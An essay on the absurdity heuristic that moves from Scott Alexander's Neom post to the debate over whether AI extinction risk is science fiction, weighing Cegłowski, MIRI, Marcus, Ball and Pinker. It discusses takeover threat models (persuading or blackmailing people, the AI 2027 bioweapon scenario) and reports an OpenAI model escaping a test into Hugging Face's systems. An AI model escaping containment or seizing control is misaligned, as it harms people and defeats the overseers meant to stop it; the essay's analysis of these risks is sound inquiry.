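In 2022 Alexander made fun of Neom, a development planned by the Saudi government that was to include a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader objected that he was using the absurdity heuristic. Alexander took the objection seriously in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, because he believes in ideas that many people find absurd, such as the multiverse and the danger from AI.

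His defence is that every argument rests on a judgement of absurdity somewhere. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build for a tenth of what everyone else pays. He could check that by studying their past projects, but then he would be assuming that they aren't hiding some amazing construction technology. His only argument against such a secret is that it would be absurd, and any other argument he found would need assumptions of its own.

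He seems to be right that the chain has to stop somewhere, but some stopping places are better than others. Nobody has much experience of buildings as long as a country, so a feeling about them is weak evidence. The calculation still relies on intuitions, but they are about construction costs and how hard it is to keep a huge project secret, which people have a great deal of experience with.

Alexander's rule for persuading other people is to stop at the first point where the audience agrees. Hardly anyone he was writing for thought Neom was a good idea, so he could simply call it absurd, but that isn't enough when people are divided. As a young man he read a book defending extrasensory perception, went looking for rebuttals, and found sceptics who only laughed at it.

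The rule doesn't help a person thinking alone, who has no audience to satisfy. They would be closed-minded if they questioned none of their assumptions, but they could never finish questioning all of them. Yet the man who hears about evolution and dismisses it because he thinks monkeys can't turn into humans is plainly doing something wrong, and Alexander wants to know how to avoid the same mistake. He thinks Yudkowsky's three cases are true but help mainly when someone else has supplied the facts. He offers four remedies of his own and calls them parts of "a mediocre answer".

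The first remedy is to make predictions and keep score. If things you gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas as absurd too quickly, and you would do better to answer 50% to everything. This works only for questions that get settled, so you can't practise on one like the origin of species. Yvain also recommends listening when someone you trust asks you to look again, although he considers relying entirely on other people a coward's way out. Another remedy is to occasionally investigate something you are already sure of. One person doing this will rarely find a mistake, but if everyone does it, somebody may.

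Finally, he suggests asking why a claim has come up at all. If you guess for no reason that a random draw from a million numbers will produce 282,058, you can dismiss the guess without thought. Neom deserves a second look only because a government proposes to spend $500 billion on it, so a sceptic has to explain why it would do that for something absurd. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree. He admits that this is nearly Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that people are wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly.

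### Which lessons survive

Yvain's claim that the absurdity heuristic doesn't work very well holds for false reports and bare summaries, which are how people usually learn what strangers believe. The heuristic can work quite well on fair accounts. The same limit applies when he extends his claim to things that sound "really, really absurd". If a belief still seems wild after a sympathetic expert has explained it, that is some evidence against it.

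The duty to pay attention to what many intelligent people believe still holds, but it demands less. It is reasonable to ask someone to spend an hour on a fair account of a belief, but not to keep reading until they can answer every argument, which is how Alexander got lost in Velikovsky. The number of believers also matters less when they didn't reach their belief by weighing evidence. One commenter pointed out that many theists say outright that they believe on faith.

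The lesson about the cafe, that a poor explanation is weak evidence against a belief, holds up best. After 2013, Alexander could have added that an impressive explanation may be weak evidence for one. He also still stood by the line about the royal road. He ended the Neom post with it and added, "Sometimes there isn't even a muddy goat path."

The remaining warning is that a good explanation of other people's bias may be false. Alexander knowingly came close to ignoring it when he attributed Neom to a megalomaniac king. The woman in Cairo had also followed his fourth remedy when she asked herself why anyone would believe in evolution and settled on atheism and wounded pride. One way to test such an explanation is to check whether people without the supposed motive hold the same belief. Hers fails because many devout biologists accept evolution, and Hameed found Muslim doctors who regard it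 as the way God created life. Alexander's would fail too if engineers with nothing to gain or fear from the Saudi government thought the building would work.

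## The charge that AI risk is science fiction

Alexander took the objection to his Neom post seriously partly because he believes in AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who reject this claim often call it science fiction. They judge it by what it resembles, like someone who rejects Genesis because talking snakes belong in fairy tales.

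### The robot that was too funny

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued the charge well in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. The talk criticized *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine could pass human intelligence, improve itself very quickly and then pursue goals that leave no room for people. In the text of the talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but adds that enough people take it seriously "that we have to take them seriously". This is nearly Yvain's rule about beliefs that many intelligent people hold.

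Before attacking Bostrom's argument, he sets out six premises: thinking minds exist, the brain is ordinary matter, many other kinds of mind are possible, computers can still get much smaller and faster, a machine mind would work at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself.

He then tells a story in which researchers build a robot to tell jokes. At first it is barely funny, with jokes like "What's grey and can't swim? A castle." After many redesigns it is funnier than any human being and is helping with the work. One weekend, while the researchers are at home, it rewrites itself over and over. On Monday it greets them with a joke and they die laughing. The rest of humanity soon dies the same way, and the robot builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse.

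Cegłowski says that this is a caricature and that he wants to "vaccinate" his listeners against Bostrom's argument. But a caricature would work equally well against a true argument. The story keeps Bostrom's steps and gives the machine a sillier goal, so a listener who laughs at it still doesn't know which of the six premises is false.

Cegłowski goes on to give eleven arguments against the substance of the case for AI risk. Without them, he would have been doing what Maher did in Yvain's telling.

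### Cats, emus and a lazy roommate

Several of the eleven arguments are about whether intelligence brings power. Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus in the 1930s and failed. Other arguments are about what a machine would want. Bostrom's readers often discuss an imaginary AI that runs a paperclip factory and kills everyone for the iron in their blood. Cegłowski thinks a mind that complex would have complex motives and would be more likely to write poems about paperclips. He also doubts that intelligence always comes with ambition, because the cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

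He also doubts that a machine could keep improving itself. A person can't become a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of their brain that is good at neurosurgery, and an AI's abilities may be just as interconnected. The successful AI of 2016 got better by training on enormous amounts of data, and it had no obvious part to tweak repeatedly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, published a point-by-point answer in 2017, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI answers the cat example by arguing that people are much easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats are, and that a program with an internet connection could do all three without a body. It answers the emu example by arguing that repeated contests favour the cleverer side. People used to fight rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI also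 argues that companies have every reason to build machines that solve more kinds of problem, and little reason to build a perfect *Warcraft* player. A surgeon cannot upgrade their own brain, but a program that found a faster way to do its own calculations could install the change and restart.

These replies show that Cegłowski's analogies don't rule out the danger, but they don't show that it is likely. MIRI left open whether Cegłowski was right about the AI of the time, and answered that the problem was worth starting on early even if smarter machines were a long way off. Cegłowski was right that data mattered enormously, but the same method went on to produce far more capable systems without any of the neat self-modification he was objecting to.

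He argues that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing perfect values into a machine at the first attempt. That is a good objection to one proposed remedy, and MIRI agreed that a sensible plan must tolerate mistakes. But the argument also seems to count against him, because it gives us reason to doubt that engineers could keep control of something cleverer than they are.

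### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski says a person can judge a strange claim by its arguments (the inside view) or by the record of similar claims and the people who make them (the outside view).

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of questions, their case seems unanswerable. But they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski sees similar warning signs among people who fear AI: they multiply huge numbers by tiny probabilities, expect a godlike machine that may make them immortal, and need money.

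Cegłowski has a personal reason to prefer the outside view. As a young man in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about UFOs while driving home at night, and he would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, sure that one was about to abduct him. He credits Alexander's 2013 essay on learned helplessness, which is about distrusting good arguments, for describing this kind of gullibility. He does not draw on Alexander's 2009 essay about the talking snake, which would have weighed against the outside view.

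MIRI accepts that people should consider an idea less likely to be true when it looks "weird or crankish". But an idea's oddity matters mostly as a clue to how good the arguments for it will be, so it should count for much less once a person has heard them. For example, many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without looking at the engineering, would have lost.

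Who is right depends on how well the listener can judge arguments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the record of such prophecies gives a new one a one in a thousand chance of being true. An expert who is convinced by 90% of true prophecies and 1% of false ones is convinced by this one. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the probability rises to about 8%. A more persuadable listener is convinced by 90% of true prophecies and 60% of false ones. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.15%. MIRI's advice suits the expert, and Cegłowski's suits the more persuadable listener. Even the expert needs the record to set the starting probability.

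The outside view doesn't clearly favour Cegłowski on AI anyway. MIRI pointed out that Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on AI, were among those who took the problem seriously.

One of Cegłowski's own examples also counts against his argument. He imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, a keen alchemist. Newton would learn that people can now turn base metals into gold, that the gold gives off invisible rays that kill, and that two handfuls of another metal can blow up a city. Cegłowski admits that much of modern physics would sound to an alchemist like "pure mysticism". He uses the example to argue that people understand minds as badly as alchemists understood matter, which may well be true. But an alchemist who judged the textbook by its resemblance to mystical writings would have been wrong to reject it.

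### Why a good story is a bad sign

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor tried to turn the charge that AI risk is ridiculous into a proper argument. The contributor thought the case for AI risk was at least as strong as that argument, but wanted to know how much weight the ridicule deserved.

"Talking Snakes" argues that, among the ideas a person has heard of, those that resemble science fiction are more likely to be bad. Bad ideas tend to disappear before most people hear of them, unless they make good stories and end up in films.

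Suppose that out of a thousand ideas about the future, a hundred are true, and that a tenth of the true ideas and a tenth of the false ones make good stories. Suppose also that a person has a 50% chance of hearing about an idea if it is true or makes a good story, but only a 2% chance if it is false and dull.

| Ideas a person has heard of | Good story | Dull story |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 45 |
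| False | 45 | 16 |

Only 10% of the storylike ideas in the table are true, compared with about 74% of the dull ones, so resemblance to fiction does count against an idea one has heard of. But 10% of the original thousand ideas were also true. People talking about an idea is normally evidence for it. When the idea makes a good story, their talk stops being evidence, but the idea is no less likely to be true than it was before anyone mentioned it.

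The argument applies fully to someone who knows about AI risk from *The Terminator*, but much less to someone who heard about it from researchers who had worked through the problem.

One reader objected that if writers choose ideas because they look cool, and looking cool has nothing to do with coming true, then an idea's resemblance to fiction should not change how likely we think it is. This is correct for someone who starts from all possible ideas, but not for someone who starts from the ideas they have heard of. The same reader noted that fiction also influences what engineers try to build. Engineers succeeded with tablet computers but failed with jetpacks.

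Others said that ridicule is fine for deciding which ideas to examine, but anyone who has studied the arguments should either find a flaw or move towards believing them. Someone answered that the Marxist case for the collapse of capitalism was probably very persuasive too. The reply was that the Marxist case had always sounded rather vague.

Resemblance to fiction doesn't support AI risk either, so a film is no better reason to fear AI than to dismiss the risk. Novelists choose events for drama and often get the details wrong as a result. MIRI observes that stories about war between humans and machines usually give both sides a chance, because a one-sided war would be dull.

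The 2023 post also used the outside view more directly. Human wealth has been growing for about 12,000 years, and extinction would break the trend. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller lists failed prophecies. He quotes H. G. Wells declaring that the end of "everything we call life" was near, and Hans Morgenthau saying in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Most of the forecasters he quotes sounded certain, though, which is a different mistake from giving a disaster a 10% chance.

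Some LessWrong readers replied that nearly every species that ever lived is extinct. They also pointed out that no civilisation can look back on its own extinction, so its history will always seem reassuring. But as another reader pointed out, humanity might still expect to last thousands of years, or a million, judging by other species, so their extinction is no reason to fear the next ten years.

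### The critics of late 2026

People made the charge again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, answered on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He complains in the subtitle about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but he also has a real objection. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every person, and he says he has never seen anyone do it well. He thinks the people who predict this know nothing about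 war.

Marcus had also reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of the extinction itself weak, so he has engaged with the argument much more than the woman in Cairo did. His complaint that talk of doom has made AI companies richer is irrelevant to whether the risk is real, because the talk could have made them richer and still be true. His headline also rules out less than it seems to, since Hubinger could agree that humanity will probably survive.

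The science writer Philip Ball (2026) was ruder in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Ball asks how Hubinger arrived at 10% and suspects that the number has no basis. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball replies, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left open a route to the internet.

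This is a serious answer, and it makes the incident look more like bad security than a machine uprising. Ball then says the operators could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention". They weren't, so this is less reassuring than he intends. He also lists fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. These harms need attention whether or not extinction is possible, so they aren't evidence either way.

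In October, Ball changed his argument. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" and not about probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has imposed a story about superhuman machines on everyone else and has come to believe it. Yvain had warned against trusting this kind of explanation too readily.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) tests a cruder version of this explanation, that the companies are trying to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He adds that the heads of the companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence against a plot,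 but weaker evidence against Ball, who thinks the believers are sincere, because academics can absorb an industry's story too. However, Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has been making his case for longer. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Cegłowski had made much the same complaint when he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers".

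Pinker's point rests on a sound argument. If a conclusion needs six independent premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, they are all true only 26% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 53%. But even if a premise is false, disaster could come some other way. One LessWrong commenter thought that Yudkowsky's theory implied a risk of about 99%, but settled on 60%, made up of a 20% chance that Yudkowsky was right and a 40% chance that he was wrong and AI caused a catastrophe for a different reason. Pinker's point is a good reason not to put the risk at 99%, but putting it close to zero takes further argument.

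In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, accusing him of spreading the idea that people worried about AI were paranoid and should be ridiculed and dismissed. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the doom scenarios, beginning with the paperclip machine, and said that attacking an idea is not attacking a person. That is true, but Yvain's objection to Maher was about deciding that an idea is absurd and then not examining it, not about being impolite.

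Pinker had examined AI risk, and Alexander answered his arguments in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which quotes the first of them in full. Pinker says that intelligence is not a single power that can grow until it knows everything. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. Both could be right, because a machine might have to run experiments as people do and still be far better at science than any person.

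Alexander also wrote that he would like to read Pinker's words aloud to him and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. This is odd because "Talking Snakes" warns against rejecting beliefs for sounding absurd, but he also answers the argument.

In November, Pinker borrowed the phrase for the first heading of his next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The essay opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories, kills almost everyone with hidden biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker quotes the passage accurately, but he presents an ending without the steps that lead to it, so a reader's disbelief at this point is very weak evidence against the forecast.

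The essay is long, however, and Pinker doesn't rely on that disbelief. Four days later, Hollis Robbins published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical verdict on both men in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Robbins, Pinker calls estimates of the odds of extinction "moods with decimal points" and argues that machines will go on depending on chips and electricity that people supply. The notice for a podcast with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), adds the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

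The point about electricity is good because it identifies something that would have to change before the disaster could happen. According to Robbins, Alexander answers that people will hand control over to the machines. Robbins scored the exchange two and a half points to one in Pinker's favor, and told them both that they had wasted their readers' time.

### What events can settle

Later events have already tested some of these disagreements. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, and Alexander recalls that Pinker doubted larger models would do much better. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

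In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. METR, an independent evaluator, had reported that August on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who had dismissed such abilities or behaviour as science fiction was wrong.

Neither finding shows that AI will cause human extinction. The agents got into a company's computers, which falls far short of defeating people who are trying to stop them, and Marcus's question about how machines would do that is still fair. No one can score the prediction of extinction the way Todd scored the others. Nobody would be left to score it if it came true, and ten safe years wouldn't show that Hubinger was wrong to say 10%, because things with a 10% chance usually don't happen.
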